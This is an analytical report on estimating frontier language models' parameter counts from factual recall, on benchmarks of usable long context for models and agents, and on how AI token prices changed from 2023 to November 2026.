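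Li wrote 1,400 questions and sorted them into seven tiers of 200. One of the easiest asks for the capital of Norway. A fifth-tier question asks when Eliot, Maine, was founded (1810), and a seventh-tier one asks which body of water a minor river in northern Russia flows into. He set the tiers by testing six reference models of increasing size, from one with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question went into the third tier, for example, if the third model answered it and the second did not. None of the six could answer the questions in the seventh tier.

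OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions, but about 82% of its suggestions were easy, regardless of the difficulty requested. Li took most of the harder questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and from records of computer scientists' publications. Questions about a scientist ask for a research field and also for a paper, colleague or institution, because a model could easily guess a popular field.

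To turn scores into sizes, Li tested 93 open-weight models whose sizes he knew, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a straight line:

A = 0.159 × log₁₀(N) + 0.242

Here A is the share of correct answers, averaged over the tiers, and N is the total parameter count in billions. A model with ten times as many parameters scores about 16 percentage points higher. The line accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910). GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, and solving the equation for N gives about 4.7 trillion parameters.

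The scale is logarithmic, so a change of one percentage point in the score changes the estimated size by about 16%. When Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the rest, the typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 86% of predictions were within a factor of three. His 90% range extends a factor of 3.2 either way, so for GPT-5.5 it runs from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters.

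Some errors are much larger. The line estimates Nvidia's Nemotron-70B at about 490 billion parameters, seven times its actual size, and Llama 4 Scout at 18 billion when it has 109 billion. Above a trillion parameters, the line is fitted almost entirely to DeepSeek V4 Pro and two closely related Kimi models. An estimate of 4.7 trillion is nearly three times the size of the largest model used to fit the line.

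The method estimates total parameters better than active ones. Among mixture-of-experts models, the total count accounted for 67% of the variation in scores and the active count for 41%, which makes sense if facts are spread across all the sub-networks. Researchers can therefore use a model's speed to estimate its maximum size and its factual knowledge to estimate its minimum. Both limits are rough, as the sevenfold overestimate of Nemotron's size shows.

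### Three estimates for GPT-5.5

The 4.7 trillion figure comes from a revised version of the paper. The first version estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters, and that number spread on Twitter. Benjamin and Lawrence then reran the analysis for a post on the forum LessWrong, *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, and found two problems that affected the result.

The larger discrepancy was in the scoring. The first version gave one point for a right answer, zero for declining to answer, and minus one for a wrong answer, so a model that guessed badly could score below zero on a hard tier. According to the paper, these negative scores were kept, but the code replaced them with zero.

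Raising negative scores to zero mostly helps small models, because they guess wrongly more often. But it increases the estimates for large ones. A simplified test with two tiers illustrates why:

| Model | Easy tier | Hard tier | Average | Average with floor at zero |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.6 | −0.8 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| 1 trillion parameters | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Closed model, size unknown | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

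The two known models differ in size by a factor of 1,000, or three tenfold steps. Without the floor, their averages differ by 0.7, so each tenfold step adds about 0.23. The closed model scores 0.1 more than the trillion-parameter model, which is less than half a step, so its estimated size is about 2.7 trillion parameters. With the floor, the known models differ by only 0.3, so each step adds 0.1. The closed model's answers and score are unchanged, but its 0.1 lead is now a full step, so its estimated size rises to 10 trillion.

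The real data followed this pattern. Benjamin and Lawrence found that removing the floor lowered the average score from about 0.05 to −0.39 for models under a billion parameters, but only from 0.57 to 0.51 for models above 500 billion. The line became about twice as steep and fitted less well, with R² falling from 0.917 to 0.815.

The other problem was faulty questions. Benjamin and Lawrence flagged 131 of the 1,400, mostly because a name could refer to more than one person or place. One question asked which country Cape Simpson is in and accepted only Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica also have a Cape Simpson. A quarter of the questions about researchers had a similar fault.

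Removing the floor and the flagged questions lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a range from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. The researchers warned readers not to treat this as the model's true size, because they meant to show how much the estimate depended on the scoring. A check against a model of known size supports that caution. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, but the original method estimated 3.1 trillion and the corrected one 680 billion. Kimi K2.5 was also one of the six reference models, which tends to inflate its score.

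Li responded by removing the penalty for wrong answers, so no tier can score below zero and the floor makes no difference. He also dropped 89 ambiguous questions and used a slightly larger set of open models.

| Analysis of GPT-5.5 | Wrong answer | Floor at zero | Estimate | 90% range |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Li, first version | −1 | Yes | 9.7 trillion | 3.2–29 trillion |
| Benjamin and Lawrence | −1 | No | 1.5 trillion | 0.26–8.3 trillion |
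| Li, revised | 0 | No effect | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15.1 trillion |

Under the old scoring, with a penalty of −1, the revised paper estimates GPT-5.5 at 4.9 trillion parameters with the floor and 1.5 trillion without it, so Li's own data reproduce the replication's result. The estimate with the floor is now about half the original 9.7 trillion. The ambiguous questions can't explain much of that drop, because Li found that removing them moved frontier estimates by less than 5%. The change in the set of open models may explain part of it.

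Li defends the new scoring on the grounds that it leaves nothing to adjust. That makes the result harder to tune, but the scoring still favours models that guess when unsure, because they are sometimes right and lose nothing when they are wrong. The estimate for GPT-4.1, which almost never declined to answer, is 2.2 trillion parameters without a penalty for wrong answers and 1.2 trillion with a penalty of −1. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.7, which often declined, rises from 538 billion to 1.2 trillion when the penalty is added.

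The general relationship between size and recall held up much better than the individual size estimates. Benjamin and Lawrence confirmed that larger open models recall more rare facts under every scoring rule they tried. They also found that total parameters predict recall better than active ones, though by less than the R² values suggest, and confirmed Li's finding that recall at a given size has not improved over time. The dispute is therefore mainly about how to extrapolate the relationship to models larger than any whose size is known.

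### Models that decline to answer

The revised method gives Claude Opus 4.8 about 236 billion parameters, with a range of 74 to 753 billion. Taken literally, the estimates imply that Anthropic's Opus models shrank by more than four-fifths in two releases, from about 1.3 trillion parameters for Opus 4.6 to 538 billion for Opus 4.7 and 236 billion for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 would then be less than half the size of Claude Sonnet 5, a model from Anthropic's cheaper line with an estimated 584 billion.

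Li doesn't believe this. The later Opus models decline to answer far more often, and the test scores a refusal the same as not knowing the answer. The effect is even clearer in two earlier Sonnet models. On fifth-tier questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15% of the time and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, declined 85% of the time. Their overall scores, 72.6% and 51.1%, correspond on the fitted line to about 1.1 trillion and 49 billion parameters. That 22-fold difference probably reflects how Anthropic trained the models to behave much more than it reflects their size.

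The published range doesn't account for this kind of error. It describes the scatter among open models after Li excluded the ones that refused most. Opus 4.8 could therefore be larger than the range's upper limit of 753 billion parameters, and Li describes such estimates as lower bounds.

A model's settings can also change its estimated size. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17.3 percentage points higher when it wrote reasoning tokens before answering. On the fitted line, that corresponds to a 12-fold difference in estimated size, although the model's weights were the same in both tests.

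Some Opus models may really have shrunk. Li also compared models by their mistakes, since two models with the same weights often give the same wrong answer to an obscure question. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were both wrong on 15 of the hard questions but never gave the same wrong answer, which suggests that Anthropic trained them separately and so could have changed the size. The evidence is weak because it rests on only 15 questions, and a refusal is not evidence of what a model has learned.

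### Musk's figures for Claude

In April 2026 Elon Musk said Anthropic's Sonnet has 1 trillion parameters and its Opus has 5 trillion. Anthropic has published no figures to check the claim against. Musk's numbers are exactly two and ten times the half-trillion he gave for his own Grok 4.20, so they may be rough multiples. He also runs a competitor, and Grok looks more efficient if its rivals are much larger.

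The table compares Musk's figures with estimates based on the models' factual recall. Sizes are in trillions of parameters, with 90% ranges in brackets. Musk's figures are assumed to refer to the Claude models on sale at the time.

| Model | Li, revised | Benjamin and Lawrence | Musk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.77 (0.24–2.5) | 0.66 (0.12–3.8) | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 (0.50–5.1) | 1.4 (0.25–8.0) | 5 |
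| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.74 (0.23–2.4) | 1.1 (0.20–6.5) | 5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.69 (0.22–2.2) | 0.77 (0.14–4.4) | 0.5 |

Musk's figure for Sonnet fits both sets of estimates. His figure for Opus is three to seven times their central values, but it falls within three of the four ranges. Li's estimate for Opus 4.6 is now 1.6 trillion parameters. The first version of the paper put it at 5.3 trillion, close to Musk's figure, but that estimate included the scoring floor. Refusals make Claude models look smaller than they are, so 5 trillion parameters is possible for Opus, but there is no good evidence for it beyond Musk's statement.

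His figures for Grok are more informative, because he knows those sizes. The recall method estimates 0.69 trillion parameters for Grok 4.20, compared with his figure of 0.5 trillion, and 2.0 trillion for Grok 4, compared with his 3 trillion. If he reported the sizes accurately, the method was off by a factor of about 1.5 each time, which is typical of its errors on open models.

### Erdil's two forecasts

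In December 2024 Erdil gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, would have more parameters than GPT-4. He expected these models in the first half of 2025. Claude 4 came out in May and GPT-5 in August.

This forecast was probably right for most of the leading companies, though nobody outside them can be sure. The revised recall estimates are 2.0 trillion parameters for GPT-5, 2.1 trillion for Grok 3 and 3.0 trillion for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all above GPT-4's reported 1.8 trillion. However, the range around each estimate includes sizes below 1.8 trillion, and Benjamin and Lawrence put GPT-5 at 1.3 trillion.

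It may be fairer to measure GPT-4 with the same test, on which it scored 68.6%. That score corresponds to about 620 billion parameters on the fitted line, so the method probably underestimates the model's size. GPT-5, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored at least 7 points higher. Claude's size is unclear, since the estimate for Opus 4.1 is 847 billion parameters with reasoning tokens and about 100 billion without them.

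The evidence conflicts even for Grok. Musk's figure of 3 trillion parameters would make Grok 4 much larger than GPT-4, but *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, an account of its launch, lists 1.7 trillion, slightly below GPT-4's reported size. The forecast would look worse if it also covered open-weight models, because DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were both smaller than GPT-4's reported size.

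Erdil also gave a 60% chance that frontier sizes would grow less than tenfold in the three years after these models came out. He thought the cost of running very large models would limit their size. By his estimate, hardware available in 2024 could serve a model of about 100 trillion parameters, but it would cost $3,000 per million output tokens and generate only 10 to 20 tokens a second. He expected most customers to do better with a model of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that generated more reasoning tokens. The Decoder reported the forecast without the 60%, which made it sound more certain than it was.

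The forecast's three years run until the middle of 2028, so it is too early to judge. If the starting point was 2 to 3 trillion parameters, the forecast fails only if a frontier model reaches 20 to 30 trillion by then. No released model with a known or stated size is close, and Grok 5 would fall well short at its announced size. The top of the estimated range for GPT-5.5 is 15.1 trillion, which is also too small.

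### The fall after GPT-4 and the later rebound

OpenAI's models very probably got smaller after GPT-4. Even the top of Erdil's range for GPT-4o, 400 billion parameters, is less than half the lowest common estimate for GPT-4, which is about 1 trillion. GPT-4o's lower price could just reflect a lower profit margin, but the model is also about twice as fast as GPT-4 Turbo, which a lower margin doesn't explain. Quantisation and better software might account for some of the extra speed.

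Factual recall scores also suggest that GPT-4o has fewer parameters than GPT-4, but the estimated drop is smaller. GPT-4o scored 65.4%, about 3 points below GPT-4, which corresponds to a drop from 620 to 390 billion parameters. That difference is well within the method's error, so it can't confirm Erdil's estimate of an eightfold drop. The evidence that Anthropic's models shrank is weaker still, since it depends heavily on an assumed markup.

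The later rebound is also likely to be real, at least at OpenAI. GPT-5.5 scored 17 points higher than GPT-4o, which corresponds to a 12-fold increase in size. If the two models' errors are independent, the 90% margin on the difference is about 11 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. The increase wasn't steady, since the releases from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.

At xAI, the rebound depends on which models one compares. NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk Unveils Grok 4.5 Private Beta, Claims AI Rivals Claude Opus* (2026) reported that the 1.5-trillion-parameter model behind Grok 4.5 was about three times the size of the one Grok's users had at the time. But xAI called the older model "v8-small" and the newer one "V9-Medium", so some of the increase may come from comparing a small model with a medium one. Grok 4.5 was half as large as Grok 4 by Musk's figures, or almost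 as large if Grok 4 really had 1.7 trillion parameters.

There is therefore fairly good evidence that some leading models returned to roughly GPT-4's size in 2025 and 2026. GPT-5.5 is the main candidate for a released model far larger than GPT-4, but plausible estimates of its size range from a fraction of GPT-4's to about eight times as large.

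## Tests of how much context models can use

A model may accept a million tokens and still answer questions about most of them poorly. Researchers measure usable context, the longest input at which a model performs a given task at a stated accuracy. They usually set the same kind of task at several lengths and record how the score falls. Usable context varies so much between tasks that a figure is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

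### What the tests ask of a model

The simplest test hides one sentence in a long, unrelated text, like a needle in a haystack. For example, it might put "The spare key is under the blue pot" in the middle of a history of canals and ask where the spare key is. Both the sentence and the question contain "spare key", so the model only has to match words. The database company Chroma notes that models usually do well on this test, which has led people to think that long context is largely solved. Scores drop sharply when the question and the needle share no wording, for example if the question asks where someone who is locked out should look.

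MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution) tests whether a model can tell near-identical items apart. It fills the context with a long conversation that contains the same request several times, each with a different response. Here is a miniature version:

| Position | Request | Response |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Poem about rain | Rain taps the tin roof |
| 2 | Letter about rain | Dear Ann, it rained again |
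| 3 | Poem about rain | Rain fills the ditch |
| 4 | Poem about snow | Snow rests on the gate |
| 5 | Poem about rain | Rain is gone by noon |

If the question asks for the second poem about rain, the model should reproduce "Rain fills the ditch". Three candidates match the words in the question, so the model also has to track their order. The hardest standard version has eight candidates, or needles, in up to a million tokens. The score is the average similarity between the model's text and the original, so a score of 74% doesn't mean the model got 74% of the questions exactly right.

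Fiction.liveBench tests whether a model can follow a story of up to 192,000 tokens. An answer may depend on events in distant parts of the story, so a model can't always find it in a single sentence.

An agent, a model that uses software tools over many steps, has a harder job because it starts with almost no text and has to decide what to read. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) gives agents tasks such as collecting exam dates from a course website and a mailbox and entering them in a spreadsheet. What the agent reads accumulates in its context as it works.

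### The length at which a model still scores 80%

Epoch AI turned two of these tests into a single number, the input length at which a model scores 80%. It used Fiction.liveBench and the two-needle version of MRCR. For each model and each test, it fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of length:

accuracy = a − b × log₁₀(length)

It then solved for the length at which accuracy equals 80% and averaged the two results. Suppose a model scores 95% at 1,000 tokens and 85% at 10,000. It loses 10 points for each tenfold increase in length, so its line reaches 80% at about 32,000 tokens.

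| Model | Release | Context window | 80% length |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24 September 2024 | 2 million | 6,855 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 1 million | 122,505 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 5 April 2025 | 10 million | 464 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 April 2025 | 1 million | 13,643 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 1 million | 2,434 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 200,000 | 125,941 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 May 2025 | 1 million | 25,747 |
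| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 June 2025 | 1 million | 876,930 |

Llama 4 Scout has the longest window in the table and the shortest 80% length. The June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro has a window one tenth the size of Scout's, but its 80% length is about 1,900 times Scout's. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o3 two days apart, and o3 has a fifth of GPT-4.1's window but about fifty times its 80% length.

Part of o3's lead probably comes from the reasoning tokens it writes before it answers. Epoch AI lists four models both with and without the label "8k", which appears to mean a budget of 8,000 reasoning tokens. The labelled entries have 80% lengths four to eight times as long as the unlabelled ones, although their context windows are the same.

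Epoch AI reported that the 80% length of the top models rose more than 250-fold in the nine months to June 2025. That matches the rise its fitted trend of 3,000-fold a year would give over the 254 days between the first and last models in the table. The highest 80% length in the table rose 128-fold. Without the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, it rose 21-fold, to 141,892 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

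The trend's 90% interval runs from 200-fold to 20,000-fold a year, or from about 40-fold to nearly 1,000-fold over those 254 days. Epoch AI concluded only that usable context was probably growing faster than context windows. Even the 21-fold rise supports this, because it works out to about 78-fold a year, compared with 30-fold for windows.

### Why the exact lengths are unreliable

The figures for the four versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro differ by a factor of 64. Google may have improved the model between March and June, but that can't explain why the figure fell ninefold between 25 March and 9 April. Both entries have "03-25" in their full names, so they may be the same model.

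Much of the instability comes from the logarithmic scale. In the worked example, raising every score by 2 points would raise the 80% length from 32,000 tokens to 50,000. If the model lost only 4 points for each tenfold increase in length, the same 2 points would more than triple the 80% length. The estimates are therefore least stable for the models that handle long text best, because their scores fall more slowly as length increases.

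The 877,000-token figure also relies on extrapolation, because Fiction.liveBench stops at 192,000 tokens and the best models still score above 80% at that length. Averaging two lengths can also hide a large disagreement. For example, 100,000 and 1.65 million tokens average 875,000. For some models, Epoch AI had scores on only one test and estimated the other length from it, although the two are only loosely related (R² = 0.37).

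These lengths can distinguish models as far apart as Scout and Gemini, but not rank models within a factor of ten of each other. They also apply only to fairly easy tasks. On eight-needle MRCR, the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 80% only at the 8,000-token setting.

### Scores near a million tokens in 2026

Developers have since moved to the eight-needle version of MRCR v2, a revision of the test. The table gives percentage scores by prompt length. Anthropic and OpenAI tested their own models, and Context Arena, an independent site, tested Gemini 3 Pro.

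| Model | Release | 128K–256K | 256K–512K | 512K–1M |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 10.8 | – | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 45.4 | – | 24.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 77.0 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 91.9 | – | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 79.3 | 57.5 | 36.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 59.2 | – | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 87.5 | 81.5 | 74.0 |

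All these models predate GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), GPT-5.5 came out about seven weeks after GPT-5.4 and scored twice as high at the longest context lengths. Both models have a context window of about a million tokens.

A gain at one length may not carry over to a longer one. In Google's own figures, collected in *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro scored 77.0% at 128,000 tokens and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.9%. At a million tokens, both scored 26.3%.

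Small differences between models' scores mean little. GPT-5.5 scored 83.1% at 64K–128K tokens and 87.5% at 128K–256K, though the longer task should be no easier. *Long Context Benchmarks* also lists scores of 63.9%, 70.0% and 77.0% for GPT-5.2 near 256K tokens, depending on who ran the test and how they averaged the results. At a million tokens, Context Arena's score of 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro is close to Google's 26.3%, which suggests that the model's low score is real.

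### Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6, it advertised a score of 76% at a million tokens and called the result a qualitative shift in how much context a model can use. Two months later, Opus 4.7 scored 32.2%. Comparing the two models fairly requires matching prompt length and the amount of reasoning allowed.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 uses the label "1M" for prompts of 524,000 to 1,024,000 tokens, essentially the range that OpenAI calls 512K–1M. Some of these prompts exceed the model's public limit, but counting only the ones that fit changed the score by less than a percentage point.

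The reasoning setting made little difference to Opus 4.6, which scored 76.0% at maximum effort and 78.3% with a budget of 64,000 reasoning tokens. A comparison by All Things How, based on the Opus 4.7 system card, reports a fall of 46 points from the 78.3% figure and a fall of 33 points at 128K–256K. Both falls are far larger than the 2-point difference between settings, and larger than the 13-point spread among GPT-5.2's scores.

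The fall is therefore probably real, though the evidence comes from Anthropic's own testing. OpenAI lists the same two scores for Opus 4.7, but most likely copied them from Anthropic. R&D World noted that the 76% for Opus 4.6 was self-reported and had not yet been independently verified.

Most other results moved in the opposite direction. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) described the new model as a meaningful upgrade with better coding and sharper vision. The index and mathematics scores below come from Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7*.

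| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 156 | 157 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software repair) | 53.4% | 64.3% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research mathematics) | 27% | 32% |
| GraphWalks search, 256K | 61.5% | 76.9% |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 83.7% | 79.3% |
| MRCR, 128K–256K | 91.9% | 59.2% |
| MRCR, 512K–1M | 78.3% | 32.2% |

Opus 4.7 had mixed results on GraphWalks, another long-context test. The test fills the context window with a network of points, each named by a random string, and asks which ones are exactly a given number of steps from a starting point. If A leads to B and C, and B leads to D, then D is the only point two steps from A. Opus 4.7 improved on its predecessor by about 15 points in this search at 256,000 tokens, if Anthropic used the same problems for both models. On a related task, finding every point that leads directly to a given one,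 it scored 93.6%, compared with its predecessor's 95.1%.

Opus 4.7 got much worse at telling near-identical passages apart, but its overall long-context ability may not have declined. Anthropic published a testimonial from a customer who found the model's long-context performance the most consistent of any they had tested, though companies choose which testimonials to publish. Anthropic also says that Opus 4.7 makes better use of notes saved in files and so needs less context at the start of a new task. That would make the weakness matter less to some users, but it wouldn't help someone who pastes in forty drafts of a contract and asks about the sixth.

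It is hard to tell whether later models recovered, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, lists GraphWalks as its only long-context test. There is a case for dropping MRCR, since few real documents contain eight near-copies of the same passage. But dropping it just after the score had halved makes the decline harder to follow.

### Agents that collect material as they work

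Zeng and colleagues built LOCA-bench from 15 office and data tasks that they could make larger without changing the instructions. For example, an agent might have to check the stock of a shop with a few dozen products or several hundred. They measured a task's size as the number of tokens an agent would need to read to see everything relevant. At each size they ran 75 versions and counted a run as successful only if the final files and records were correct.

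| Model | Context window | 8K | 32K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 400,000 | 72.0% | 60.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200,000 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.05 million | 64.0% | 40.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 200,000 | 69.3% | 42.7% | 20.0% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130,000 | 78.7% | 61.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 200,000 | 76.0% | 42.7% | 10.7% | 5.3% |
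| Kimi K2 Thinking | 260,000 | 74.7% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.7% |

At 128K tokens, every model completed under 40% of the tasks. Yet GPT-5.2 scored 85.6% on eight-needle MRCR at 64K–128K, so finding the right passage in a long text is only part of an agent's work. The gap between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 at 128K is three or four runs out of 75, too few to say which is better. Gemini 3 Flash had by far the longest context window and scored well below both, though it comes from Google's cheaper line.

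Zeng and colleagues traced several failures. One agent read the first 100 of more than 200 products, found none that qualified, and stopped as if it had seen the whole catalogue. Another correctly retrieved a machine's vibration reading of 1.61 but later recorded it as 2.46. Others ignored exam details in emails or changed column names they had been told to keep.

Some of this has causes other than a failure to use context. Beyond 96,000 tokens, most agents stopped making more tool calls even though there was more to read. Gemini 3 Flash's runs at the 128K size averaged only 101,000 tokens, so it probably never saw some of the material it needed. An agent also has more chances to make a mistake in a larger shop, however good its memory is.

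### Summarising the history instead of widening the window

An agent that is running out of context can shorten its history. When the conversation approaches a set length, the model can summarise the older part and continue from the summary, a method Anthropic calls context compaction. Software can also delete old tool results, or let the model save notes in files. In programmatic tool calling, the model writes a short program that reads the tool results and returns only the answer, so most of the material never enters the context.

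Zeng and colleagues compared these methods on LOCA-bench at 128,000 tokens:

| Method | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full history | 38.7% | 21.3% | 10.7% |
| Deleting old tool results | 40.0% | 24.0% | 12.0% |
| Summarising the history | 36.0% | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Notes in files | 44.0% | 30.7% | 8.0% |
| Programmatic tool calling | 49.3% | 30.7% | 24.0% |

Summarising had no clear effect, changing each model's result by about two runs out of 75. It let DeepSeek-V3.2 work far past its 130,000-token limit, to an average of 1.48 million tokens per run, but the model succeeded in only about two more runs with nearly eight times as much text. Programmatic tool calling helped all three models and shortened their runs by a quarter to nearly a half. Opus 4.5 improved from 34.0% to 40.0% with the researchers' version and to 49.3% with Anthropic's.

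Summaries worked much better in Anthropic's tests on BrowseComp, where a model searches the web for hard-to-find facts. Opus 4.6 summarised its history whenever it reached 50,000 tokens, a twentieth of its window, and could use up to 10 million tokens in total. Raising this limit from 1 million to 10 million improved its accuracy on the hardest questions. The older Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing from a higher limit, so the benefit depends on how well the model uses the method.

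The difference between the two benchmarks probably comes from how much detail the agent must keep. An agent searching for one fact can discard a hundred useless web pages and keep a line about each, so summaries can replace much of a longer window and the agent can get through far more text than its window holds. An agent filling in a table of exams needs every date and room number exactly, and a summary may drop them.

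### Window size as a measure of progress

Epoch AI's figures show that the usable share of the advertised window varies so much between models that a buyer can't estimate it even roughly from the window alone. The 80% length was 0.005% of the window for Llama 4 Scout, 0.2% for GPT-4.1, 63% for o3 and 88% for the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures don't support the rule of thumb, repeated in *Long Context Benchmarks*, that models can use 60 to 70% of their window, or any other fixed share.

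Changes in window size are an equally poor guide to changes in ability. GPT-5.4 accepts about a million tokens, while OpenAI's published MRCR scores for GPT-5.2 stop at 256,000. The two models' scores differ by less than 3 points at every length where both were reported. GPT-5.4's longer window lets users send more text, but its score drops to 57.5% in the first range beyond 256,000 tokens. GPT-5.5 later scored higher at those lengths without a longer window, and Opus 4.7 lost accuracy even though its window did not shrink.

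The context window still sets an upper limit, since a model can't compare two passages that don't fit in it together. But a longer window is evidence of progress only if the model stays accurate at the added lengths. By that standard, Anthropic's million-token window was little evidence of progress in Sonnet 4.5, which scored 18.5% on MRCR near the limit, but strong evidence in Opus 4.6, which scored 78.3%.

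## List prices and what users pay

Companies publish their token prices, which are easier to trace than model sizes or usable context. The input price of OpenAI's leading model fell until August 2025, rose eightfold by September 2026, and then dropped by a fifth that November. What users pay also depends on how long their prompts are, how much of the text the provider has cached, and how many tokens the model splits it into.

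### Prices since GPT-4

The table gives standard prices in dollars per million tokens, before any surcharge for long prompts. Each date is a month in which the price applied.

| Model | Maker | Date | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 30.00 | 60.00 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | December 2024 | 2.50 | 10.00 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 1.25 | 10.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | December 2025 | 1.75 | 14.00 |
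| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | March 2026 | 2.50 | 15.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | April 2026 | 5.00 | 30.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | 10.00 | 50.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November 2026 | 8.00 | 40.00 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | March 2024 | 15.00 | 75.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | November 2025 | 5.00 | 25.00 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | 10.00 | 50.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | July 2026 | 5.00 | 25.00 |
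| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | September 2026 | 4.00 | 20.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | November 2026 | 8.00 | 40.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | June 2025 | 1.25 | 10.00 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | November 2026 | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 3.00 | 15.00 |
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | November 2026 | 1.50 | 4.50 |

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), an economic study of token prices, collected many of the older figures. The GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 figures come from two price trackers, ModelPricing's *OpenAI API Pricing* and VePrompts' *OpenAI*. For 2026, the main sources are OpenAI's *API Pricing* and later price pages, TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), and the blog of Willison (2026), a programmer who records model prices at release. Willison described DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, as almost at the frontier for a fraction of the price.

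### The fall, the rise and the cuts

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI's input price fell by a factor of 24, but its output price fell only by a factor of six. A customer who sent three input tokens for every output token would have paid about an eleventh as much per token for GPT-5 as for GPT-4. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts o3 model prices by 80% and launches o3-pro today*, Google was already charging much less than OpenAI for similar performance before OpenAI cut the price of its o3 reasoning model in June 2025. In November, Anthropic launched Opus 4.5 at a third of the price of Claude 3 Opus.

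OpenAI's prices were rising again by December 2025. GPT-5.2 cost 40% more than GPT-5, and GPT-5.5 cost twice as much as GPT-5.4. By September 2026 OpenAI's leading model cost eight times as much as GPT-5 for input and five times as much for output. Anthropic did not change the price of Opus, but in June it introduced Fable 5 at double that price.

Price cuts began with the cheapest models. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, dates the first large cut to 30 July, when OpenAI lowered GPT-5.6 Luna from $1 to $0.20 for input and from $6 to $1.20 for output. GPT-6 Luna launched in September at $0.10 and $0.50, about a tenth of what GPT-5.6 Luna had cost in June. Anthropic and OpenAI cut their flagship prices last, by 20% each in November. After the cut, GPT-6.2 Astra still cost 6.4 times as much as GPT-5 for input. Google plans to double the price of Gemini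 4 Carbon on 1 December 2026.

These price changes don't consistently follow capability. As models improved, prices fell up to 2025 and then rose in early 2026. In November, prices fell again while scores on Artificial Analysis's combined index rose. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026) reports a score of 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 57 for GPT-6 Astra. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic ने लॉन्च किए Claude Fable 5.2 और Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 65 for Fable 5.2 and about 49 for Fable 5.1.

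### Following a product name or the strongest model

Whether prices rose or fell in 2026 also depends on which models one tracks. Both companies added a more expensive line above an existing one, so the price of the best model could rise while every existing line got cheaper. The table compares input and output prices per million tokens.

| Series | Starting price | Price in November 2026 | Input change | Output change |
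|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus | $5 / $25 (Opus 4.5, November 2025) | $4 / $20 (Opus 5.5) | −20% | −20% |
| Anthropic's strongest | $5 / $25 (Opus 4.5, November 2025) | $8 / $40 (Fable 5.2) | +60% | +60% |
| OpenAI's Sol | $5 / $30 (GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026) | $2 / $10 (GPT-6.2 Sol) | −60% | −67% |
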